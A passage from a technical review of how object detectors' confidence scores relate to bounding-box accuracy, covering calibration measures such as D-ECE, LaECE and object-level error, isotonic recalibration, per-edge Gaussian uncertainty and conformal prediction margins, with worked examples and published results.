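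Their alternative has the detector predict how close each pixel is to the centre of its object, and software compares this map with the one that the drawn box would imply. If the box covers only the front half of a ship, the two maps differ. On a benchmark of ship photographs, AP at an IoU of 0.75 rose from 77.2 to 79.1 with this method but fell to 75.9 with a predicted IoU. AP at 0.5 stayed near 90 in all three cases. On DOTA, a larger set of aerial images, AP averaged over the ten thresholds was 36.1 for the baseline, 36.8 with a predicted IoU and 38.5 with the pixel maps. The loss from *Correlation Loss*, which had helped on COCO, left the DOTA score at 36.1.

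### High scores on loosely fitting face boxes

Zhang (2022), in *Bounding-box deep calibration for high performance face detection*, counted how many high-scoring boxes were loose. Zhang ran a simplified version of the TinaFace detector on the training set of WIDER FACE, a large collection of photographs with labelled faces. A detection was "high confidence" if its score was above the average, calculated from the top N detections in each image, where N was the number of labelled faces in that image. Of 87,476 such detections, 22,981 (26.3%) had an IoU between 0.5 and 0.8.

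Most of them were near the upper end of that range. Zhang counts 17,940 between 0.7 and 0.8 and 854 between 0.5 and 0.6, although the groups add up to slightly more than the stated total. On a face 20 pixels wide, a sideways shift of just over 2 pixels lowers the IoU to 0.8, so many of these boxes may need little or no correction.

It is also unclear how often the detector was at fault. Zhang found that in some disagreements both boxes were reasonable, in some the detector's box fitted the face better than the human one, and in a few the human label was wrong. Zhang concluded that inconsistent labels were the main cause. Replacing suspect labels with the detector's boxes and retraining improved several face detectors on two benchmarks, which supports this conclusion. But the detector had learned from these same labels, so it may have copied some of their errors. Where it did, the two boxes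 would agree, and the mistake would not be counted as a disagreement.

The 26.3% is thus the rate at which a detector disagreed with the labels on images it had already seen. The rate could well be higher on new images. The full TinaFace also mixes a predicted IoU into its score, so the result may not describe a pure class score. It does show that a detector can give a face an above-average score and still differ considerably from the label on where the face begins and ends.

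### Detectors prompted with text

Open-vocabulary detectors detect objects described in a text prompt, so they are convenient for labelling new kinds of objects. Their scores depend on object size and other factors as well as the fit of the box. Soon and Hsieh used the same form of prompt for 640 image-category pairs from COCO. For YOLO-World, the correlation between score and object size was 0.637, and the mean score was 0.145 for small objects and 0.615 for large ones.

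Size can create a correlation between score and IoU even if the score contains no information about the box. An error of a few pixels lowers IoU more for a small object than for a large one, and small objects also tend to get lower scores. Score correlates with size at 0.637, so if IoU correlated with size at 0.5, size alone could produce a correlation of about 0.32 between score and IoU. A fair test would compare boxes on objects of similar size.

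Prompt wording also changes the score, often with little change to the box. *LexiDet-OVD* (2026) reworded prompts for the same objects in COCO images. When two prompts both led Grounding DINO to an object, the two boxes had a mean IoU of 0.91, but the variance of the scores implies a typical spread of about 0.13. YOLO-World's boxes agreed more closely (0.95), with a similar spread in scores. A reviewer who sees 0.80 after one prompt and 0.67 after another may therefore be looking at nearly the same box, though this agreement doesn't show that either box is correct.

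Score and fit can even move in opposite directions. *User Prompting Strategies and Prompt Enhancement Methods for Open-Set Object Detection* compared prompts on 264 augmented-reality images:

| Detector and prompt | Mean IoU | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, ordinary description | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Grounding DINO, category name only | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Grounding DINO, overly detailed description | 0.59 | 0.69 |
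| YOLOE, ordinary description | 0.63 | 0.48 |
| YOLOE, category name only | 0.62 | 0.54 |

Replacing the description, which a language model had written, with a category name improved Grounding DINO's boxes but lowered its scores. The same change raised YOLOE's scores and made its boxes slightly worse. These scores and IoU values are averages, so they do not show how score and IoU vary from box to box. The IoU values are also on the high side, because for each object the researchers used whichever predicted box overlapped it most, even if another box had a higher score.

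A detector's highest-scoring box can fit the target poorly. *Detector Confidence Signals Presence Rather Than Occlusion in Cluttered Manipulation* (2026) tested detectors on groups of objects that a robot might have to pick up. Even when the target was fully visible, Grounding DINO's highest-scoring box had an average overlap of only 0.32 with the target's box, because it tended to enclose the whole cluster instead of the can named in the prompt. The average for OWLv2, another text-prompted detector, was 0.55. OWLv2's scores tended to fall as other objects hid more of the target, with a correlation of 0.45 between score and visibility. Grounding DINO's correlation was 0.00, so its score did not indicate how much of the target was hidden.

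Boxes around parts of objects also rank highly. Hong, Kim and Lee (2026), in *ProCal*, examined a detector's top-ranked candidates for COCO classes that it had not been trained to detect. In the top 10, 24.7% of candidates had an IoU above 0.5, a lenient threshold, with an object of these classes, and 5.7% had an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5. Partial boxes therefore made up about 19% of the candidates on such objects. Their share rose to 38% in the top 100, so the ranking does favour better boxes.

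Hong and colleagues adjusted each box's score according to how closely its contents matched phrases describing an object or a background. AP for the unfamiliar classes rose from 37.4 to 39.9 at an IoU of 0.5, and from 1.2 to 1.4 at the strictest threshold they tested. The method changes the ranking of the boxes but not their position or size, and few of the available boxes were tight enough to meet that threshold.

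### When reordering is not enough

People who label a specialised set of images often start by fine-tuning a general detector on a few hundred examples. *Losing the name before the box* measured how this affects the detector's boxes on other kinds of objects. The researchers fine-tuned detectors on sets of 247 labelled images, then tested them on 21,861 COCO objects whose classes were missing from the new label list. They counted an object as covered if any of the detector's top 300 candidate boxes reached a given IoU with it, regardless of the predicted class.

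For YOLOX, an earlier YOLO detector, coverage at an IoU of 0.5 fell by 10.5 points after fine-tuning on one dataset and by 17.8 on another. Counting all 8,400 candidates instead of the top 300 reduced the losses to 0.8 and 2.4 points. For most of the objects behind the original loss, the detector still drew acceptable boxes but now ranked them below the top 300. Reordering the candidates could therefore recover at most 87% to 92% of the loss at this IoU, and only about half at an IoU of 0.7.

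Faster R-CNN showed the same pattern. Increasing the number of candidates from 300 to 3,000 recovered 72% and 69% of the loss at 0.5 on the two sets, but only 35% and 27% at 0.7.

To separate the effect of ranking from the effect of box coordinates, the researchers combined the old detector's choice of candidates with the new one's coordinates, and the reverse. They could do this because each candidate in Faster R-CNN and YOLOX starts from a fixed place in a grid. For Faster R-CNN at 0.7, the change in coordinates alone accounted for 71% and 85% of the loss. For YOLOX, it accounted for 30% and 40%, less than the change in ranking. The two effects interact, so their shares do not add up to 100%.

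These two detectors rank boxes by a general score for whether a region contains an object, so the experiment does not directly test class scores. It does qualify the finding from VarifocalNet that most of the loss comes from ranking boxes rather than drawing them, because many of the boxes themselves are worse after narrow fine-tuning. OWLv2's coverage fell the most, from 98% to 78% at an IoU of 0.5 and from 90% to 38% at 0.7. It still put a box near most of the objects, but the box often no longer fit closely.

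## Calibration studies: what a calibrated detector score promises

Halving every score a detector gives would not change its AP or the correlation between its scores and IoUs, but a reviewer who saw 0.45 instead of 0.90 beside a box would probably treat it differently. Calibration concerns the values of the scores. To test it, researchers group boxes with similar scores and compare each group's average score with the share of its boxes that are correct. That share depends on the IoU threshold for counting a box as correct, so a detector can be perfectly calibrated even if most of its boxes need correction.

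### Two measures that disagree

The usual measure, detection expected calibration error (D-ECE), comes from *Multivariate Confidence Calibration for Object Detection* by Küppers, Kronenberger and colleagues (2020). Software sorts the boxes into bins by score, for example 20 bins of equal width, and computes

D-ECE = Σₙ (|I(n)| / |D|) × |prec(n) − conf(n)|

The sum runs over the bins, numbered *n*. |I(n)| is the number of boxes in bin *n*, and |D| is the total number of boxes, so fuller bins count for more. conf(n) is the mean score in the bin, and prec(n) is its precision, the share of its boxes that have the right class and reach a fixed IoU with a reference box. The formula takes the absolute difference between the two, so scores that are too high and scores that are too low both add to the error. Papers usually multiply the result by 100.

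Like AP at a single threshold, precision does not reflect how well the passing boxes fit. Oksuz, Joy and Dokania (2023), in *Towards Building Self-Aware Object Detectors via Reliable Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration*, therefore propose localisation-aware expected calibration error (LaECE). For a single class, it is

LaECE = Σⱼ (|Dⱼ| / |D|) × |p̄ⱼ − precision(j) × IoU(j)|

Here D contains all boxes that the detector assigned to the class, and Dⱼ contains those in bin *j* of 25. p̄ⱼ is the mean score in the bin, and precision(j) is defined as before. IoU(j) is the mean IoU of the correct boxes in the bin. The final figure is the average over all classes, which keeps common classes from dominating it.

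Suppose a detector gives 100 boxes of one class a score of 0.9. Of these, 90 reach an IoU of 0.5, and the mean IoU of those 90 is 0.65. All 100 boxes fall into the same bin, so

D-ECE = |0.9 − 0.9| = 0

LaECE = |0.9 − 0.9 × 0.65| = |0.9 − 0.585| = 0.315

The detector is perfectly calibrated as measured by D-ECE, but a box with an IoU of 0.65 can be off to one side by about a fifth of its width.

LaECE reflects the poor fit, but changing all 100 scores to 0.585 reduces it to 0 without moving any boxes. D-ECE then rises to 0.315, because 90% of the boxes still pass the threshold. Both measures can be 0 for the same scores only if every correct box fits perfectly or no box is correct.

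The new score is also useless for finding the boxes that need correcting. Suppose 45 of the 90 correct boxes have an IoU of 0.78 and the other 45 have 0.52. The reviewer sees a score of 0.585 on all 90 and on the ten false alarms.

Errors can also cancel within a bin. Suppose a detector scores all its boxes 0.8, and a quarter of them are near the image border. If it is right 90% of the time in the middle of the image but only 50% near the border, then 80% of the boxes are right overall and D-ECE is 0. To catch this, the full version of D-ECE from Küppers and colleagues also bins boxes by position and size. In this example it would give 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.15. They found that calibration got worse towards the image borders for R-FCN, an older detector. Most later papers bin by score alone.

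Oksuz and colleagues tested detectors on 45,000 images from a different source than the training images. Faster R-CNN, which uses a plain class score, had a LaECE of 43.3, while a version of ATSS that multiplies the class score by a predicted box quality had a LaECE of 15.7. The two detectors differ in other ways, but the lower error for ATSS is consistent with the theory that a score that includes box quality should be closer to a target that includes IoU.

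The same researchers showed that a detector can easily be made to look better calibrated than it is by padding its output with one-pixel boxes scored 0. These boxes are always wrong, so a score of 0 is perfectly calibrated. Adding more of them lowered LaECE but did not change AP. The researchers therefore recommend removing low-scoring boxes before measuring calibration.

### Choosing what counts as correct

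Both measures are special cases of a definition by Popordanoska, Tiulpin and Blaschko (2023), in *Beyond Classification*. The user chooses a similarity measure *L* between a box and its reference box, such as IoU, and a "link function" ψ that converts similarity into credit between 0 and 1. A detector is calibrated for a class if, at every score *s*,

E[ψ(L) | score = s] = s

In words, boxes with a score of 0.9 must earn an average credit of 0.9. The 100 boxes from the example come out very differently depending on the link function:

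| How a box earns credit | Average credit | Gap from 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 if its IoU is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Its IoU, if that is at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 0.585 | 0.315 |
| 1 if its IoU is at least 0.75, otherwise 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| A straight line from 0 at IoU 0.5 to 1 at IoU 1 | 0.27 | 0.63 |

Someone who labels images for a robot arm might choose the last row, and someone who only counts cars might choose the first. The similarity measure is also a choice. *Query2Uncertainty* (2026) counts a three-dimensional box as correct if its centre is close enough to the centre of the reference box, so a box around a lorry can count as correct even if it is much too short.

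The choice of threshold also matters in measured detectors. Küppers and colleagues graded the same detections at IoU thresholds of 0.6 and 0.75. Popordanoska and colleagues used 0.5 and 0.75, and replaced the bins with a weighted average over boxes with similar scores, which estimates the same kind of error.

| Detector and dataset | Error at the lower threshold | Error at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 19.2 (IoU 0.6) | 32.5 |
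| R-FCN, COCO | 11.7 (IoU 0.6) | 26.1 |
| Faster R-CNN, COCO (separately trained) | 20.5 (IoU 0.5) | 32.6 |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 12.0 (IoU 0.5) | 14.7 |
| FCOS, PASCAL VOC | 15.8 (IoU 0.5) | 15.6 |

The first two rows give a rough estimate of how many boxes are misplaced, if we assume that both detectors are overconfident in every bin. D-ECE is then the mean score minus the precision. Raising the IoU threshold from 0.6 to 0.75 lowers the precision but doesn't change the mean score, so the increase in D-ECE equals the share of boxes that pass at 0.6 and fail at 0.75. On this assumption, about 13% of Faster R-CNN's boxes and 14% of R-FCN's had the right class and an IoU between 0.6 and 0.75. These percentages cover only boxes with scores above 0.3, because Küppers and colleagues discarded the rest.

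The error for FCOS barely changed, but many of its boxes could still have been between the two thresholds. For example, a detector with a mean score of 0.70 might have a precision of 0.85 at an IoU of 0.5 and 0.55 at 0.75. Its scores are too low at the first threshold and too high at the second, so the error is 0.15 at both, even though 30% of the boxes lie between them. Something similar may have happened with FCOS, since its focal loss tends to pull scores down.

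Popordanoska and colleagues also turned their error estimate into an extra training loss, using IoU as the credit for each detection. Adding this loss when training FCOS on Cityscapes, a street-scene dataset, lowered the IoU-based error from 14.4 to 13.1 but raised D-ECE at 0.5 from 13.2 to 17.5. For RetinaNet, both errors fell. Improving one kind of calibration can therefore worsen the other, but doesn't always.

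### Flawed comparisons and a simple correction

Engineers can correct a detector's scores by adding a calibration loss during training or by converting the scores afterwards. Papers that proposed training losses generally reported that the losses worked better. In *On Calibration of Object Detectors*, Kuzucu, Oksuz and colleagues (2024) found several faults in those comparisons.

Researchers calculated AP on the 100 highest-scoring boxes per image but D-ECE only on boxes scoring above 0.30, so the two figures described different sets of boxes. The fixed cut-off also favoured certain methods. Cal-DETR, a detection transformer with calibration built into its training, had the lowest D-ECE at 0.30, but a simple conversion of the scores after training did better at every other cut-off.

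Researchers had also fitted the conversions on images from one dataset and tested them on another, which put the simple methods at a disadvantage. Some of the detectors were also undertrained. Under the old settings, the ordinary Deformable DETR had a D-ECE of 13.8 on Cityscapes, and Cal-DETR had 8.4. With longer training and larger images, the figures fell to 2.9 and 4.0.

Kuzucu and colleagues also object to averaging D-ECE over several IoU thresholds, as Popordanoska and colleagues had done. A box with an IoU of 0.6 is correct at a threshold of 0.5, so its score should be 1, and wrong at 0.75, so its score should be 0. The average error for that box is ((1 − *p*) + *p*)/2 = 0.5 whatever its score *p*, so no score is better than any other.

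Kuzucu and colleagues recommend correcting the scores with isotonic regression, a standard statistical method. It needs labelled images that the detector has not trained on. The method pairs each box's score with an outcome, which may be the box's IoU or a pass or fail, then finds the function from old scores to new ones that fits the outcomes most closely without ever decreasing. For example, four boxes might have scores of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 and IoUs of 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.85. The middle two IoUs are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 0.65, and the new scores are 0.50, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.85. With thousands of boxes, the result is a step function that software can apply to new images.

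Kuzucu and colleagues tested Deformable DETR on COCO, with both measures based on an IoU threshold of 0.5:

| Method | D-ECE | LaECE |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 12.8 | 13.2 |
| Cal-DETR, calibrated during training | 8.7 | 12.9 |
| Isotonic regression on pass or fail | 1.3 | 15.7 |
| Isotonic regression on IoU | 10.2 | 8.9 |

The simple correction clearly beat the method built into training, but it depended on suitable images. When the researchers fitted it on another dataset, D-ECE was 14.2, worse than with no correction. The last two rows show the conflict from the worked example in a real detector. Fitting scores to pass-or-fail outcomes nearly eliminated D-ECE but made LaECE worse.

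Isotonic regression can give two boxes the same score, but it never reverses their order within a class. It also acts on boxes the detector has already selected. In the earlier suppression example, recalibration would lower box A's score, but the better-fitting box B would remain deleted. For the same reason, isotonic regression on pass or fail left AP at 44.1.

To see how much the corrected scores indicate about individual boxes, Kuzucu and colleagues measured the gap between each score and the IoU of its own box, counting a false alarm as having an IoU of 0. They also measured a form of LaECE that uses each box's actual IoU even below 0.5, so that the correct score for a box with an IoU of 0.48 is 0.48 instead of 0.

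If the ten failures in the 100-box example are on empty background, changing all scores from 0.9 to 0.585 brings LaECE to 0 but lowers the per-box gap only from 0.315 to about 0.18. Similarly, across 14 real detectors on COCO, isotonic regression reduced the binned error from 10.6–34.4 to 6.7–8.9, but the per-box gap after correction was still between 19.3 and 24.6. A corrected score therefore typically differed from the box's actual IoU by about 0.2, although false alarms account for part of that difference.

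The comparison includes two detectors whose scores were trained on IoU, Generalized Focal Loss and VarifocalNet. Before correction, their binned errors were 13.7 and 13.9, close to Deformable DETR's 12.7 and about half of Faster R-CNN's 27.0. After correction, their per-box gaps were 24.0 and 24.6, slightly larger than Faster R-CNN's 23.5. Their training apparently put the scores on a more suitable scale, but there is no sign in this test that it helped them identify the individual boxes that fit badly.

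### Measuring calibration object by object

Detection transformers present another difficulty because they keep duplicate predictions and give them scores close to 0. Park, Sobolewski and Azizan (2024), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Detection Transformers*, found that many of these duplicates still had well-placed boxes. They explain that training might pair any duplicate with the object, and a random box would then produce a large loss.

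Users have to choose a score cut-off to remove surplus boxes before they use the output. A poor choice can still give a low D-ECE. A very high cut-off leaves a few boxes that are almost certain to be right, and the calculation excludes objects without a box.

Park and colleagues therefore average over reference objects instead of boxes. For one object, their object-level calibration error (OCE) at an IoU threshold τ is

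Σ_c (y_c − p̄_c)²

The sum runs over the classes *c*. The value y_c is 1 for the object's true class and 0 for every other class. The value p̄_c is the average probability of class *c* over all remaining boxes whose IoU with the object is at least τ. If no box reaches τ, the error for the object is 1.

Suppose two boxes around a dog pass the threshold, with "dog" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and none for other animals. Their average is 0.5, so the error is (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25. Removing the 0.1 box lowers the error to 0.01, and removing both raises it to 1. The best cut-off therefore keeps the 0.9 box and drops the other.

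Park and colleagues add the results at IoU thresholds of 0.5 and 0.75. A box with a "dog" probability of 0.95 and an IoU of 0.60 contributes an error of 0.0025 at the 0.5 threshold, but at 0.75 the dog counts as missed and the error is 1. OCE therefore penalises a confident misplaced box, but no more than if the detector had missed the dog entirely. A high-scoring box on empty background adds nothing to the error because it overlaps no object.

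Across six detectors on COCO, OCE and D-ECE largely agreed (correlation 0.79) when the researchers kept only the predictions that best matched the objects. Selecting those predictions requires labels, so it cannot be done on new, unlabelled images.

### Fog, tiny people and disagreement among raters

A correction fitted on ordinary images may not suit the images that people have to label next. Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a correction on clear street scenes and applied it to similar scenes with artificial fog, where it reduced the binned error from 18.5 to 10.0. Three calibration methods built into training did worse than the ordinary detector, with errors between 20.0 and 24.7. The correction did not improve the detections, however. An overall error that combines misses, false alarms and poorly fitting boxes was 57.2 in clear weather. In fog, it was 69.4 before correction and 69.5 after.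 When Kuzucu and colleagues fitted a correction on COCO and applied it to photographs from another collection, the binned error rose slightly, from 16.4 to 17.2.

Weather also affects how many objects a reviewer never sees. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, looked for score cut-offs that would limit the share of missed objects to 20%. On a set of traffic photographs taken in bad weather, a single cut-off for all conditions missed 25.1% of objects in fog. Separate cut-offs for fog, rain, snow and sand kept the rate between 18.8% and 19.4%, with 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image. At night, on another dataset, staying within the 20% limit meant accepting 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

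This test counted an object as found only if a box of the right class overlapped it enough, so badly misplaced boxes counted as misses. The guarantee limits how often this happens but does not show which boxes are misplaced.

For tiny objects, IoU can be a poor target for calibration. Zhang and Su (2026), in *Correctness Metric Matters*, studied people in infrared drone images, where a person may be only 4 pixels wide and 12 high. Moving a box of that size two pixels sideways and one down lowers its IoU to 0.30, while the same shift lowers the IoU of a 32 by 96 pixel box only to 0.87. When Zhang and Su added a calibration loss based on IoU, training lowered the scores of small boxes that were only a few pixels off. The average gap between score and IoU increased at all three levels of contrast between person and background, rising from 0.069 to 0.076 at the lowest.

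They replaced IoU with a similarity that depends on the error in pixels:

similarity = exp(−*W*/*C*), where *W*² = Δx² + Δy² + (Δw/2)² + (Δh/2)²

Δx and Δy are the distances between the two boxes' centres, and Δw and Δh are the differences in width and height. The constant *C* is the average box size in the training data, here 15.6 pixels. Both shifted boxes now have a similarity of 0.87. Training towards this similarity brought the scores closer to it than training towards IoU had, and AP barely changed.

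The new measure is very lenient as a pass/fail test for boxes. Zhang and Su report that 83.8% of the boxes with an IoU below 0.5 had a similarity above 0.5, and regard these as visually correct. But a similarity of 0.5 allows a shift of almost 11 pixels, and the median person in their images is 12 pixels wide, so a box could pass while hardly touching the person. This may be acceptable for a rescue team that only needs to know where to look, but a reviewer preparing precise training labels would have to move the box.

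Every measure so far assumes that the reference box is right. If two annotators' boxes for a half-hidden dog differ only at one edge, so that one is 100 pixels long and the other 80, a detector's box that matches the longer one has an IoU of 1 with it and 0.80 with the shorter one. At a threshold of 0.9, the detection is correct by one annotator's box and wrong by the other's. If annotators in general split evenly between the two boxes, the calibrated score is 0.5, and adjusting the scores cannot determine which box is right.

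Raters can disagree about whether there is an object at all. Taylor and colleagues cite 2025 work by Hulsman and colleagues on a detector of lung nodules in CT scans. With a cut-off meant to limit misses to 10%, the detector found 91% of the nodules that at least three readers had marked, with 2.25 false alarms per scan. Under the same limit, it produced 118 false alarms per scan on a set with low agreement. These figures concern finding nodules, not drawing boxes around them, but they show how much a guarantee about scores can depend on whose labels are treated as correct.

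### Which faults leave a misplaced box with a high score

Calibration on IoU limits the share of misplaced boxes. Suppose boxes with a score of 0.9 have a mean IoU of 0.9, counting false alarms as 0. At most 40% of them can have an IoU of 0.75 or less, because a larger share would pull the mean below 0.9 even if all the others fitted perfectly. If the best boxes reach only 0.95, the limit drops to 25%. In general, the share of boxes with score *s* that have an IoU of *q* or less cannot exceed (1 − *s*)/(1 − *q*). Calibration at an IoU threshold of 0.5 gives no such limit, so every box with a score of 0.9 could have an IoU below 0.75.

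Confident misplaced boxes arise mainly when the score exceeds the box's IoU, and an evaluation with a low IoU threshold does not count this as an error. Fog can make the problem worse if the boxes deteriorate faster than the scores fall. Recalibrating on IoU removes misleadingly high scores, such as 0.9, but it lowers the score of every box that had the same original score, including the well-placed ones. It cannot separate two boxes that the detector scored the same, and this can remain true even when the calibration error is 0.

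Scores that are too low are mostly a different problem. Spare predictions in detection transformers and small boxes under an IoU-based loss can fit the object well but score low, so a reviewer may never see them or may check them needlessly. They contribute to misplaced boxes only when a looser box with a higher score replaces them.

*A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors* (2022) found that the highest class probability was fairly well calibrated in the detectors it tested, while the remaining probabilities were not. Errors in those remaining probabilities matter to someone deciding whether an animal is a dog or a wolf, but they do not affect the box around it.

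## Tests of separate uncertainty estimates for box edges

Some detectors estimate the accuracy of the box as well as giving a class score. IoU-Net makes one estimate for the whole box, while other designs estimate how far each edge may be from its true position. This edge uncertainty is separate from the class score, so a detector can score a dog at 0.95 while estimating that the right edge of the box may be off by 12 pixels.

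### A mean and a variance for each edge

An ordinary detector outputs one number per edge. The most common probabilistic design outputs two: a mean μ, which is where the software draws the edge, and a variance σ², which describes how widely the true position *x* may scatter around μ. Küppers (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection*, derives the training loss by assuming that the scatter follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve. For each edge, leaving out a constant, it is

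loss = (*x* − μ)²/(2σ²) + ½ log σ²

The reference box supplies *x*, and nobody has to label σ. A large σ shrinks the penalty for a badly placed edge, but it also raises the second term, so the network cannot lower its loss by calling every edge uncertain. The numbers for two edges, one 10 pixels off and one 1 pixel off, are:

| σ in pixels | Loss, edge 10 pixels off | Loss, edge 1 pixel off |
|---|---|---|
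| 1 | 50.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 13.19 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 2.80 | 2.31 |
| 30 | 3.46 | 3.40 |

In each column the loss is lowest where σ equals the error. But the error isn't an input to the network, so the network has to give the same σ to all edges with the same features. The average loss over those edges is lowest when σ² equals their mean squared error. The half-hidden dog's right edge is equally likely to lie anywhere within 20 pixels of the drawn one, so the mean squared error is 40²/12, or about 133, and the best σ is about 11.5 pixels.

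As a side effect, training does less to improve an edge once the network has learned to predict a large σ for it. The gradient with respect to μ is proportional to (*x* − μ)/σ², so for the 10-pixel error it drops from 2.5 at σ = 2 to 0.1 at σ = 10.

A Gaussian has only one peak, so if a lorry might end at its cab or at its trailer, the mean can land between the two, where the edge almost certainly isn't. RiO-DETRv2, the detector for tilted objects by Hu and colleagues, avoids this by assigning a probability to each of 33 candidate positions for every edge. It measures the spread with entropy, which is low when one position has nearly all the probability and high when many positions share it.

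### Noise in the image and gaps in the training

Küppers separates two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty is noise in the data, caused by blur or occlusion, for example, and more training images of the same kind do not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about the model itself. It comes from too little training data or an unsuitable network, and more data usually reduces it.

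The σ from the Gaussian loss mainly captures noise. *Overcoming the Limitations of Localization Uncertainty* (2023) found higher σ for small objects and lower-quality image regions. Excluding two classes, average σ was 34% lower for visible objects than for occluded ones. Inconsistent labels should also raise σ, since the loss counts any distance from the reference box as error, whether the detector or the annotator caused it.

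Uncertainty from gaps in the training data is harder to capture this way. Suppose the training images contain only ordinary bicycles, and in good light the detector places their edges to within about 2 pixels. Given a cargo bike on a sunny day, it draws a box around the rear half, which looks like a bicycle, so the box is 60 pixels too short. The picture is sharp and nothing blocks the view, so the features resemble those of edges that were easy to place in training. Training also never penalised a low σ on a cargo bike, so σ may well come out near 2 pixels.

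Engineers usually estimate the uncertainty that comes from a network's lack of knowledge by comparing several versions of the network. They can train the same design several times, or switch off random parts of one network on each run, and measure how much the boxes differ. *Instance-Level Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification in Object Detection* (2026) instead makes small changes to the weights of a trained detector. With *k* altered versions, this method needs *k* + 1 runs per image, however many boxes the image contains. Its summary figure for a three-dimensional box is the sum of the variances of position, size, angle and speed, so uncertainty about a car's speed can raise the figure even when the box fits.

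Disagreement between versions cannot reveal a mistake that they all learned. It is also hard to measure in detection, because software must first work out which boxes from different runs belong to the same object. *Query2Uncertainty* tried this on street scenes, and the grouping step merged neighbouring traffic cones and barriers. With the resulting uncertainty estimates, the average gap between stated and actual coverage for the box centre was 29 to 36 percentage points, compared with 4.4 for a directly trained σ.

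### Correcting σ and allowing for box size

Coverage is the usual test of σ. If the Gaussian is right, 68% of true edges lie within 1σ of the drawn edge, 90% within 1.64σ, and so on. Feng, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2019) ran this test in *Can We Trust You?* on a detector that finds cars in laser scans. The boxes kept getting more accurate as training went on, but the calibration of σ eventually got worse.

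Feng and colleagues tried two corrections on labelled scans that the detector had not trained on. One divides every σ² by a constant *T*, so *T* = 0.25 doubles σ. The other uses isotonic regression, which they adapted from scores to coverage levels. For car width, the calibration error fell from 0.286 to 0.126 with the constant and to 0.007 with isotonic regression. They warn that both methods fit the dataset as a whole and do not guarantee a better estimate for each detection. Dividing by a constant also leaves the ranking of boxes by σ unchanged, so if the cargo bike had one of the lowest σ values before the correction, it still has one afterwards.

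To find misplaced boxes, σ also has to be adjusted for object size, because the same error in pixels matters more on a small object. This means dividing σ by the box's width for the left and right edges, and by its height for the top and bottom edges. A σ of 4 pixels then becomes 0.20 for a face 20 pixels wide and 0.02 for a bus 200 pixels wide. The result can be misleading when the predicted box is much too large or too small, because the division uses that box's dimensions.

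### Margins that meet a chosen error rate

Conformal prediction sets the margin by counting errors on held-out data instead of assuming that they follow a bell curve. Suppose an engineer has 99 labelled objects that the detector did not train on, and wants to widen the detector's boxes so that they completely contain 90% of new objects. For each of the 99, software finds the smallest margin that would make the drawn box contain the whole reference box. It then sorts these margins from smallest to largest and uses the 90th. If a new object comes from the same source, the margin it needs is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the chosen margin has at least a 90% chance of being enough.

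Some methods set a separate margin for each edge of a box. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) describes the standard safeguard, which splits the permitted error rate equally among the four edges. If 10% of boxes may fail overall, each edge may fail in 2.5% of cases. If the edges fail independently, all four stay within their margins in about 90.4% of boxes. If they tend to fail together, that percentage is higher and the margins are wider than necessary.

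A complete detector also needs a score cut-off, and changing the cut-off changes which boxes need margins. Andéol, Mossina and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control*, handle this in sequence. With 2,500 held-out images and one set of error rates from their experiments, the method works like this:

1. The user fixes the error rates before looking at the held-out data: 2% for the score cut-off, 5% for the boxes and 5% for the classes.
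2. Software runs the detector, including suppression, and looks for the highest cut-off that keeps enough boxes. "Enough" can mean at least as many boxes as there are objects. To be cautious, the calculation adds one imaginary image that fails, so at most 49 of the 2,500 real images may fail. It also checks that the largest permitted margin could satisfy the limit. Finally, it computes a slightly higher cut-off without the imaginary image, for use in the next step only.
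3. Using that higher cut-off, the software pairs every reference box with the nearest remaining prediction. It then finds the smallest margin that keeps the average loss within 5%, again counting one imaginary failure. An image's loss can be the share of its objects that stick out of their widened boxes. A parallel search decides how many possible classes to list for each object.
4. On a new image, the software applies the cautious cut-off from step 2, widens every remaining box by the margin and lists the classes.

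The guarantee limits the expected loss on a new image to the chosen rate, which is 5% for boxes, 5% for classes, and 10% for the two together. This is an average over possible new images and held-out sets, so the detector could fail much more often on small objects or night scenes if it fails less often on others. The guarantee also does not cover false alarms, so it allows any number of extra boxes.

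The method assumes that the held-out and new images are independent draws from the same source, that the detector stays fixed, that enough boxes survive suppression, and that a looser setting never increases the loss. Pairing can break the last assumption, because lowering the cut-off adds boxes and may change which box is nearest. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace the loss with an upper bound that never increases as the setting loosens. If the reference boxes are wrong and the detector is right, the method widens good boxes to cover the labelling errors.

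Tests on COCO came close to the target. With DETR, 4.9% of objects stuck out of their widened boxes, but the sides of the boxes had grown by an average factor of 1.58. At that factor, a perfectly placed box of 100 by 100 pixels becomes 158 by 158, and its IoU drops to 0.40. A weaker guarantee, that boxes miss at most 5% of the objects' area on average, needed a factor of only 1.06. These were the best results from many combinations of settings, and some other combinations produced boxes as large as the image. Andéol and colleagues acknowledge that they calibrated on COCO's validation images, which may not be fully independent of the detectors' development.

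A robot that must avoid collisions can use such margins directly, but they are much less useful for choosing which boxes to review. A fixed margin of 12 pixels is the same for the best and worst boxes, and a margin proportional to box size only reflects size. Containment also only tests whether the box covers the whole object, so a box twice as wide as the object needs no margin. *TriCCOT* (2026), which detects objects in space, estimates a separate correction for each edge, either inwards or outwards. This can correct a systematic bias, such as regularly cutting off the right side, but it doesn't identify individual boxes that depart from that pattern.

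Engineers can make margins vary with the detector's uncertainty by multiplying each edge's σ by a conformal factor. With a factor of 1.5, edges with σ values of 2 and 10 pixels get margins of 3 and 15 pixels. Because the margin is proportional to σ, it identifies uncertain boxes exactly as well as σ does.

### How closely edge uncertainty follows box error

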